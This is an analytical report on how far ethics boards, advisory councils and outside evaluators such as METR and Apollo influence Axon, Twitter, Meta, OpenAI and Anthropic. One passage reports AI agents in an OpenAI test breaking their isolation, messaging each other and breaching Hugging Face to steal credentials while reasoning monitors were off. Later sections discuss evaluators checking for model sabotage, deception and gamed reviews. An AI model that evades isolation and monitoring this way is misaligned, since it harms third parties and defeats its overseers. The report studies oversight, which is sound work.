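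Less than three weeks later, on 2 June 2022, Axon announced that it would develop Taser drones for schools. A gunman had just killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The drones would be stationed in school buildings, where an operator, helped by a network of surveillance cameras, could fly them at an attacker. The board had never assessed this idea, and for years it had advised Axon against constant surveillance. Axon told the members shortly before the announcement, and they pleaded with the company to hold back. In an interview quoted in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Taser drone plans halted after ethics board resignations*, Smith defended the decision, saying that the drone could save lives and needed to be part of the public debate about school safety.

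Nine of the twelve members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June. They said they could not accept that Axon had rushed ahead without the consultation it had promised, though they had always known they were only advisors and had seen the company reject their advice before. Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) reports that Axon paused the drone project the same day, saying it had only meant to start a conversation. The board disbanded soon afterwards.

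This board does not seem to have been captured. After four years of fees and friendly meetings, most of its members opposed a product that the chief executive badly wanted, and then resigned over it. Nor did a seat on the board keep an earlier critic quiet, since one of the nine who resigned worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had signed the critical letter in 2018.

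One could still argue that the board helped Axon by spending a year on a list of safeguards that the company could use without the board's approval. The members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, and said this was why they had been firm about the safeguards.

The board was less successful at holding Axon accountable. Axon kept its promise to consult the board when that meant some meetings and a little delay, but broke it when Smith saw a reason to hurry. The board's vote did not stop the drone. The resignations and bad publicity probably did, but a board can use resignation as leverage only once. By January 2023, Friedman and colleagues reported, Smith was trying to persuade teachers and policymakers to support armed drones. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) describes the halt as temporary and reports that Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

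### Face recognition came back in 2025

On 2 December 2025, Axon and the police in Edmonton, Canada, announced a trial of body cameras with face recognition. According to an Associated Press report in Sentinel Colorado, the cameras looked for about 7,000 people, including 6,341 whom police had flagged as dangerous or likely to escape and 724 others wanted on serious warrants. The roughly 50 officers taking part would not learn of matches while on patrol, because staff would analyse the results later at the station. Police said the trial would run until the end of the month, and only in daylight.

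Axon had not promised to avoid face recognition permanently, and the old board had expected to reconsider it as the technology improved. So the useful comparison is with the conditions the board set in 2019.

Smith (2025) wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that the technology had become significantly more accurate and that Axon was doing early field research, not launching a product. People would review every match, and Axon would set the system to avoid false matches even if it missed some people on the list. But Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. The board had wanted equal performance before Axon deployed the technology at all. Smith could reply that Axon needs a field trial to measure how the technology performs in the field.

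Friedman, who had chaired the old board, wanted Axon to publish its evaluations and thought neither police nor vendors should make this decision alone. "They found an agency willing to go ahead," he said, "and they're just going ahead." Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police force's privacy assessment on the day of the announcement and was still reviewing it after the trial began.

Some of the obligation survived. Smith felt the need to explain the trial in light of the 2019 decision, and wrote that face recognition still had to meet a higher standard. But Axon now decided for itself whether it had met that standard, and Friedman could question the company only through the press.

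By then Axon had another panel, the Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which it had announced in late 2022. Schuett and colleagues say the council gives feedback on a limited number of products. Smith wrote that Axon was proceeding with "insights" from this council but did not describe them. A company that loses a critical board can appoint another and cite it in public, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the new members agreed with the decision.

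### Twitter's council depended on its managers

Twitter set up its Trust and Safety Council in February 2016 with about 40 organisations, among them the Anti-Defamation League, which fights antisemitism, and Samaritans, a suicide prevention charity. It eventually had around 100 members, who were unpaid and advised on problems such as harassment, child abuse and self-harm. Having so many members gave Twitter contacts in many countries, but also made it easy to ignore any one of them.

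Some members felt neglected well before the company changed hands. In 2019, *Wired* reported that members had written to Twitter's leaders to complain about months without updates and policy changes made without consulting them. Twitter consulted members on other rules but made the final decisions in private, so any particular rule is difficult to trace to their advice.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and cut much of its staff. On 8 December, three members of its Trust and Safety Council resigned, saying that users' safety was getting worse. Four days later, less than an hour before a scheduled meeting with the remaining members, Twitter dissolved the council by email. The company wrote that it still wanted outside views but that the council was not the best way to get them. Musk had earlier promised a new council on content moderation, but dropped the idea.

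Patricia Cartes, who had set up the council as a Twitter employee, told the Associated Press that closing it removed the company's checks and balances. She said members from around the world could warn Twitter how a new rule or product might affect people where they lived, and contrasted this with Musk's habit of polling his followers. That is a good argument for having such a council, but this one could not delay a decision, so "checks" is too strong a word. By then, most of the managers who had built the council had left, and their successors had no obligation to keep it.

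### Would a better design have helped?

Schuett and colleagues wrote their paper partly in response to the failures at Google and Axon. They divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee should usually choose a board's first members, and that the board should then appoint their successors. A careful committee might have prevented the staff revolt at Google. But Axon's board already had a large say in choosing its new members, and Axon still did not listen to it. They would also let a board remove a member only by a special majority and for a serious reason, never for a view on a particular decision. That protects individuals, but none of these four boards ended because a company removed its members one by one. DeepMind and Twitter each closed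 the whole body, which a rule about removing individuals would not have prevented.

The more relevant proposal is to make the board a separate legal entity, as Meta's Oversight Board is, with a contract and several years of funding paid in advance. A contract can bind a company after the executives who signed it have left. If Twitter had signed one with its council, Musk would have had to honour it, break it or wait for it to expire. A separate board could also work for several companies and continue if one of them left.

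An outside body also has drawbacks. It may get information later and understand less about how a company works. Members of Axon's ethics board thought they had most influence before engineers had designed a product, when changes were still easy to make. A company may be slower to share such early plans with a body that can take it to court. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such a strong commitment. They also note that even a binding ruling cannot physically stop a company, which can break the contract and accept the legal consequences.

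They do not test their proposals, and they say that most of a board's value depends on whether its members are willing and able to do the job. Axon's board members seem to have been both, but they lacked time between hearing of the school drone and reading about it in the news. A narrow contract might have given them that time without giving them a veto. For example, if the contract had required 60 days' notice to the board of any new weapon, Smith would have broken it by announcing the drone within days of the Uvalde shooting.

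## Do the standing councils and boards at AI companies change decisions?

Four standing bodies advise or oversee OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and their powers differ widely. OpenAI's well-being council can only give advice. Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect company directors. Formal power alone would give the council the least influence and the trust the most.

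### OpenAI's council and the adult mode

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI grew out of informal conversations. During 2025, the company asked some of the council's future members which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that their teenager might be in distress. OpenAI said their advice had shaped the tone of the messages to parents. When it announced the council on 14 October, it promised regular check-ins and meetings but repeated that it remained responsible for its own decisions.

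Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. The post surprised OpenAI's staff, according to The Decoder. OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, about three months after publicly committing to it.

The members objected mainly because they thought that erotic conversations could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would get access to them. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council that it planned to go ahead anyway.

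In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode again to prioritise other work, but said the feature was still coming. The Wall Street Journal then revealed the council's opposition. On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. OpenAI had still not set a launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic content remained in force.

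The council got the outcome it wanted, but OpenAI had several other reasons to stop:

- **Age checks.** OpenAI's system for estimating users' ages had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had around 100 million underage users a week, so an error rate that high could have let in as many as 12 million of them. OpenAI told the Journal that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, as Engadget reported.
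- **Other priorities.** OpenAI closed its video app Sora in the same week. Adult mode would not have contributed much to the business, according to heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*.
- **Investors and staff.** heise online also reports that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive. Employees had warned about compulsive use and about users seeking ever more extreme material.

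The council's advice had no visible effect in January, when only the company had heard it. It may have mattered more in March, after the Journal published it. An investor who already disliked the feature could then point out that OpenAI's own experts had linked it to suicide. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists the advisors among those whose pushback ended the project. OpenAI also said it would wait for long-term research, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Waiting would be a sensible response to the council's worry about dependence, but employees had raised similar worries.

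Faults in the age checks and the feature's low business value could explain the March delay even if the council had no influence. They explain the indefinite halt less well, because a company can fix its age checks and return to the project later. The council probably added to the pressure for a halt, mainly because someone leaked its views. OpenAI had not given the council a way to publish them.

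The council has found it easier to influence features that OpenAI already wanted to build. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) credited the council and a separate network of doctors with helping on a "trusted contact" feature, which lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify if they may need support. Good advice on such a feature could matter a great deal to someone in a crisis, but OpenAI gave up little by following it, so this is weak evidence that the company feels obliged to listen.

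The council's membership may also have changed. Engadget described it in March as a group of eight, but OpenAI's page listed six members by June and mentioned no departures.

### Meta obeys the Oversight Board on single posts

Meta has promised to obey the Oversight Board's rulings on particular posts, and the Board says Meta always has. The Board has issued more than 200 of these rulings in about five years, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026).

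The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions in 2024, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Meta loses almost nothing by restoring or removing one post.

The Oversight Board can have a much larger effect through its policy recommendations, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but can reject. According to the annual report, Meta has implemented, is working on or says it already follows 74% of them. *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's later review of its first five years, states that Meta "has implemented 75%", but the Board's count from August 2025 does not support that wording.

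| What Meta did with the recommendation | Number | Share of all 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Carried it out, with published proof | 60 | 19% |
| Carried out part of it, with published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Reported progress | 89 | 28% |
| Said it had done it or already did it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Declined it | 46 | 15% |
| Left it out of its reply or reworded it | 26 | 8% |

Published evidence shows that Meta at least partly carried out about a third of the recommendations. The true share may be higher, since some projects take years and Meta may have made changes without publishing proof. The Board has a reason to prefer the higher figure, because it makes both the Board and the company that funds it look good. But the Board did publish the breakdown readers need to check it.

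Some recommendations changed rules that affected millions of people. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous. It told the Board that this word led to more removals than any other. The Board argued that people use the word in many ways, and Meta ended the blanket ban, even though leniency on this subject could expose it to accusations of tolerating terrorism. Afterwards, the Board's data team found that, among posts with over 50,000 views, the daily number containing the word was 19.5% higher. The team compared two periods without a control group, so news events could account for some of the rise.

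Meta also began labelling AI-generated and altered content in 2024, as the Board had recommended after a case about an edited video of President Biden. But in May 2026 it refused the Board's recommendation to write a separate standard for AI-generated content, according to *Oversight Board recommendations*, Meta's public list of replies. On the same day, it agreed to carry out part of a recommendation to show users where such content came from.

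### The January 2025 policy changes

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States and loosen its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. These changes mattered far more than a decision about any single post, and the Board had no power to block them.

The Board sharply criticised the changes in public that April. It asked Meta to study how they might harm LGBTQIA+ people and people in poorer regions, reduce any risks it found, and report back every six months. It also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy on hateful conduct. Meta replied in June 2025 that it was "assessing feasibility". A year later, its list still showed the same answer to all the requests. A study of worldwide effects could take that long, but Meta should have been able to delete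 one word sooner.

Meta did consult the Board before expanding Community Notes abroad. In this system, users add context to misleading posts, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta asked which factors to consider when choosing where to introduce the system. The Board advised Meta to delay in places where notes could cause harm, until tests showed that its safeguards worked. In June 2026, Meta agreed to follow part of this advice.

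Three months later, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries. It said it wanted the notes to become its standard way of adding context (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). The Board replied that they could not replace fact-checkers and asked Meta to keep both. A limited test may be consistent with the Board's call for caution. But Meta had asked for advice on how to expand the system, and the Board could raise the question of replacing fact-checkers only by speaking publicly.

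Meta reported that Community Notes in the United States had more than 1.4 million contributors and over 50,000 published notes, and that more than 200 million people saw a note in July 2026. It offered these figures to show that the system was working. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, points out that this is only about 0.036 published notes per contributor, and that the figures are weak evidence of whether notes work. The Board cannot force Meta to run a better test.

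### Who pays for the Oversight Board

The trust that funds the Board is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back money it has already committed if it dislikes a ruling. Members also serve fixed terms. These rules protect the Board's current funding, but Meta still decides whether to renew it.

In May 2026, the Oversight Board announced that Meta had committed enough money to keep the Board running through 2028. Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, wrote in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that Meta had also promised to keep referring difficult cases and responding to recommendations. Carozza praised the company for accepting a level of scrutiny that its competitors had avoided.

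Sources cited in Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* say that Meta cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, plans further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and may then stop funding it. They also say Meta has been referring fewer cases to the Board. According to Tolomia, Meta had handed over only half of the already reduced funding for 2028. The Board wants to support itself partly by advising AI companies, but this requires changes to its legal documents that Meta has not moved forward with.

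The Oversight Board has continued to criticise Meta, even though its position gives it good reason to be polite. In October 2026, its co-chairs issued another public statement about Meta's handling of the "No Kings" Instagram account and of elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board, 2026). This suggests that Meta has not captured the Board's judgement, but Meta could still weaken the Board by sending it less money and fewer cases.

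Writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) says that the Board has become an "industry-leading model of independent oversight". The Board is more reserved about its success, writing in its five-year review that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has power over something much more valuable than a post. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change after securing 20 concessions, several of them about the committee.

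The committee belongs to OpenAI's nonprofit and oversees how the company develops and releases its models. It can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but does not sit on the board. When the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

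This committee's members are part-time directors, so they are less clearly outsiders than the members of the well-being council. The nonprofit can in principle dismiss the company's directors, but as of September 2026, everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter was also a director of the company.

In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman about how the committee had used its powers. He said it had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said the company had not pushed back.

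This is better evidence of influence than OpenAI's dealings with its well-being council, because a company can lose customers and revenue by delaying a model. But OpenAI has not said which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. A week's delay to finish paperwork would be much weaker evidence than a two-month delay to fix a dangerous fault. OpenAI may not have pushed back because it respects the committee, or because the committee asked only for delays the company could easily accept.

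### The dispute over the Hugging Face attack

The main critics are lawyers and policy staff from two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public. In their report, Not For Private Gain (2026), they accept Kolter's testimony as evidence that the committee can halt releases, but they doubt that it is supervising the company closely enough and rely heavily on an incident in July 2026.

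During a cybersecurity test, AI agents that OpenAI was supposed to keep isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and stole internal credentials and private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible.

The first warning came in May, when staff noticed agents communicating but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed testing three days later. OpenAI was not running its monitors for reading the models' reasoning on these tests.

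The committee's mandate covers development as well as release, so it could have asked about all of this. OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee. The committee failed if staff told it and it allowed the tests to continue, but if nobody told it, the company's reporting system failed and made the committee's power to intervene useless. OpenAI has since said that the committee will oversee the company's investigation.

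Not For Private Gain suggests that the committee probably lacks the staff to do its job. The restructuring agreements require the company to supply the nonprofit with the people and resources it reasonably needs. By September, the nonprofit had hired people for grantmaking and general operations, but it had announced no staff to help oversee the company. When asked about staff for safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Given the question, his remark may be weak evidence about oversight, but it fits poorly with agreements that make the nonprofit responsible for checking the company's safety decisions.

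The critics also complain about conflicts of interest. The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to name a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In July, it instead added two directors who serve on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Serving on both boards gives directors more information about the company, but it also means they might approve a launch at one meeting and then have to judge it at the next.

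OpenAI last revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe enough to release, in April 2025. By September 2026, the framework still did not mention that the committee could stop a release. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the framework and slow some training in the meantime.

Later in September, OpenAI delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The committee may have influenced the decision if staff held the model back because they expected the committee to object. But OpenAI was also under pressure from the Hugging Face attack and a wider campaign to slow AI development, so crediting the committee with the delay would require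 more evidence.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust has the broadest power of the four bodies but is the furthest from everyday decisions. Anthropic announced it in 2023 as an experiment in balancing the public's interests against those of shareholders. The trust owns a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, and their number was due to rise in stages to a majority of the board. Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors.

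Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit directors, the trustees do not sit on the board they help choose, so they could replace a director without giving up their own positions. But they learn less about the company than a director would, and they cannot veto a model. If they disliked a planned release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace enough of them to change the decision, and the model might be released before they succeeded.

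A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment went wrong. The AI safety writer Zach Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless, because Anthropic had not published the size of the majority required. If a few big investors could form that majority, the trustees would have reason to avoid a serious confrontation with them.

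Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has used its power to appoint directors, including Jay Kreps, the head of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. These appointments show that the trust can exercise its formal power, but not whether Anthropic has made any decision differently as a result, because its directors deliberate in private and might have chosen similar people themselves. A public dispute over a director would be much better evidence, but one may never be necessary if the trust has chosen well.

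### Formal power, publicity and closeness

Formal power explains the influence of these bodies better than publicity or closeness does, but only for decisions that a body has the right to make. Meta's Oversight Board offers the clearest comparison, because the same members issue both binding decisions and recommendations to the same company. Meta obeys the binding decisions, while published evidence shows it carrying out about a third of the recommendations. Part of the gap must be because changing a policy is a bigger step than restoring a post. Companies may also grant binding power mainly over decisions they don't mind losing.

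OpenAI's committee is a harder test because it has power over decisions that a company does not want to lose. The committee's two formal delays are few, but the well-being council, which has no such power, could not get even one launch reconsidered when it objected in private.

Publicity is less reliable because it requires an audience that the company cannot risk upsetting. It seems to have helped the council after the Journal's report, when investors and staff were already unhappy and OpenAI could drop the feature with little loss. It did much less for the Oversight Board in 2025, when Zuckerberg had personally announced the changes as a correction to years of excessive enforcement.

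Close relationships with advisors have mostly affected details, such as the wording of a message to parents. They may matter more, since Kolter's committee caused several delays just by asking for more data. A committee has to know a company fairly well to ask for the right data. But regular meetings did not ensure that anyone told the committee about the agents' behaviour before the Hugging Face attack. A few part-time directors cannot inspect a model themselves, so what they can do depends on what staff and outside evaluators report to them.

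## What happens when outside evaluators return to the same AI developer?

METR and Apollo Research have worked with some of the same AI developers for years. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of their AI systems. Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive their developers or covertly work against them. Both began by testing models from the outside, and by late 2026 both had agreements to work inside a developer. Greater access lets them report more, but it also means they lose more if the developer does not invite them back.

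### How access grew

METR started as a team at another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. In early 2023, the team tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. The team said that no one could reliably judge the model's dangerous abilities until the team had also tested the final version and trained the model further.

By 2025, OpenAI was giving outside testers much more access. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes letting them try early versions of models, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Several groups could also read a model's written reasoning, which can reveal that the model is deliberately doing badly on a test.

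Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tried to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it. Outside reviewers, including METR, examined this work over several weeks, and OpenAI changed its experiments in response. It also published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations. This comes close to accountability as Bovens defines it, because the reviewers could question the company and the company explained itself. But OpenAI had chosen the reviewers, and it would probably have faced few consequences for ignoring them.

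METR wanted to look at more than new releases. Its *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes a January 2025 article arguing that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage AI risk, because a model can already be dangerous while its developer is using it privately.

Anthropic gradually let METR see more of its private information. In October 2025, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to sabotage people's work with catastrophic results. Anthropic shared both the full and redacted texts. METR warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, again with the unredacted text (METR, 2026). The same month, it published what one of its staff had found after spending three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring.

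### The September pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

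The two companies also seemed to promise evaluators freedom to publish. Amodei said evaluators should be able to release key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But a month later, two people familiar with the negotiations said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

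The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work, and another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would make leaks less likely, but staff may talk less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is listening. An evaluator limited to one company at a time also depends more on that company and cannot compare it with others.

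On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, while Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wanted to be "publicly accountable" but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious users and some was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see this information and tell the public what they concluded.

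### What evaluators may publish

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. The table compares Apollo's terms with those of METR's assessment at Anthropic that autumn and with the contracts OpenAI described in 2025.

| | OpenAI's contracts, 2025 | METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 |
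|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Money and resources | OpenAI offers every evaluator payment or free use of its models, and some decline | METR takes no payment, but Anthropic supplies free use of its models | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |
| What the developer may remove | OpenAI must approve each publication | Any non-public information | OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
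| What the evaluator may say about it | The excerpts OpenAI published grant no right to discuss cuts | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended significantly on it | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Under OpenAI's 2025 contracts, an evaluator's own findings about an unreleased model counted as OpenAI's confidential information, and so did the terms of the contract. OpenAI said that it reviewed publications only for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results. Even so, evaluators needed OpenAI's written permission to criticise an unreleased model.

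Apollo's agreement gives it more freedom. It plans to place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. The team will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether the models have tried to do so, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can also list the questions it could not assess.

Another of its terms lets Apollo publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks and office rumours. But it could also keep unrecorded problems out of the reports, because Apollo may have no other way to establish what an engineer mentioned. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

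METR will study misbehaviour by the model in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run. METR's report could therefore be accurate and still miss a problem elsewhere in the company.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire gave up a great deal of money to stay independent, but it will still mainly serve OpenAI's staff.

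Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. OpenAI is giving the evaluators "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on the assessment, which is less access than an employee has. Former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord on superintelligence and did not mention Altman's promise. It called the agreements a first phase, so it may still grant more access.

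### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

The most detailed public example of such work is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of better AI. If each model helps build the next one, a company's abilities could grow faster than outsiders can check them.

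METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, so they had begun before Amodei made his pledge. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for the use of their models, and METR used these mostly to analyse data.

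Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and figures on training, computing power and staffing. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), this was more than METR had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied heavily on Anthropic's own measurements.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have clear instructions and results that someone can grade. The main public evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number.

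| Estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Index scores under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times |

The lower figure of 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less finely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models.

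METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but it was very unsure of this figure. It was more confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since people can write code much faster and still have to wait for a training run to finish.

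Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind METR's overall judgement. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR wrote that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. However, some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

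METR's right to disclose the redactions was valuable because readers might otherwise have mistaken the published evidence for the whole case, and would not have known how much they were taking on trust. But they still could not tell whether METR had interpreted the missing evidence correctly. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it.

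The finding does not show whether METR was independent. Anthropic's staff broadly agreed with it, and it supported Amodei's argument that AI was advancing fast enough to need a slowdown. It may also have appealed to investors, but it showed the public that a company calling for a slowdown was itself speeding up. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

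*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of METR's technical staff, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. The staff may have changed their minds because the evidence was good, but the redactions prevent experts with no ties to Anthropic from checking it.

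### Disagreements over Anthropic's risk reports

METR has shown more independence in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report about AI automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR said the survey proved little because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the company's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed largely because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

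METR then published two versions of its review. The first covered Anthropic's report as originally written, and the second accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR told readers to rely on the first. This was a good way to handle revisions, because if METR had published only the second, Anthropic could have corrected its mistakes before the public learned of them.

The May review also shows an advantage of returning to the same company. METR had criticized Anthropic for overlooking the chance that AI would greatly speed up research well before it could do all the work. Three months later, METR was measuring that speed-up inside Anthropic. A new evaluator might have spent much of those eleven weeks learning what to ask.

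Anthropic published its next risk report in August 2026, and METR reviewed two parts of it. The first review, listed in METR's *Updates* under 20 October, covered misalignment, the danger that models pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was again that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

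METR published the second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on 5 November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. This was awkward because developers use such thresholds to decide when they need to take more care.

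METR could also see that the public and private versions of the August report left different impressions. Publicly, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2x, and it said the true figure could plausibly be higher. It also thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible. But according to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

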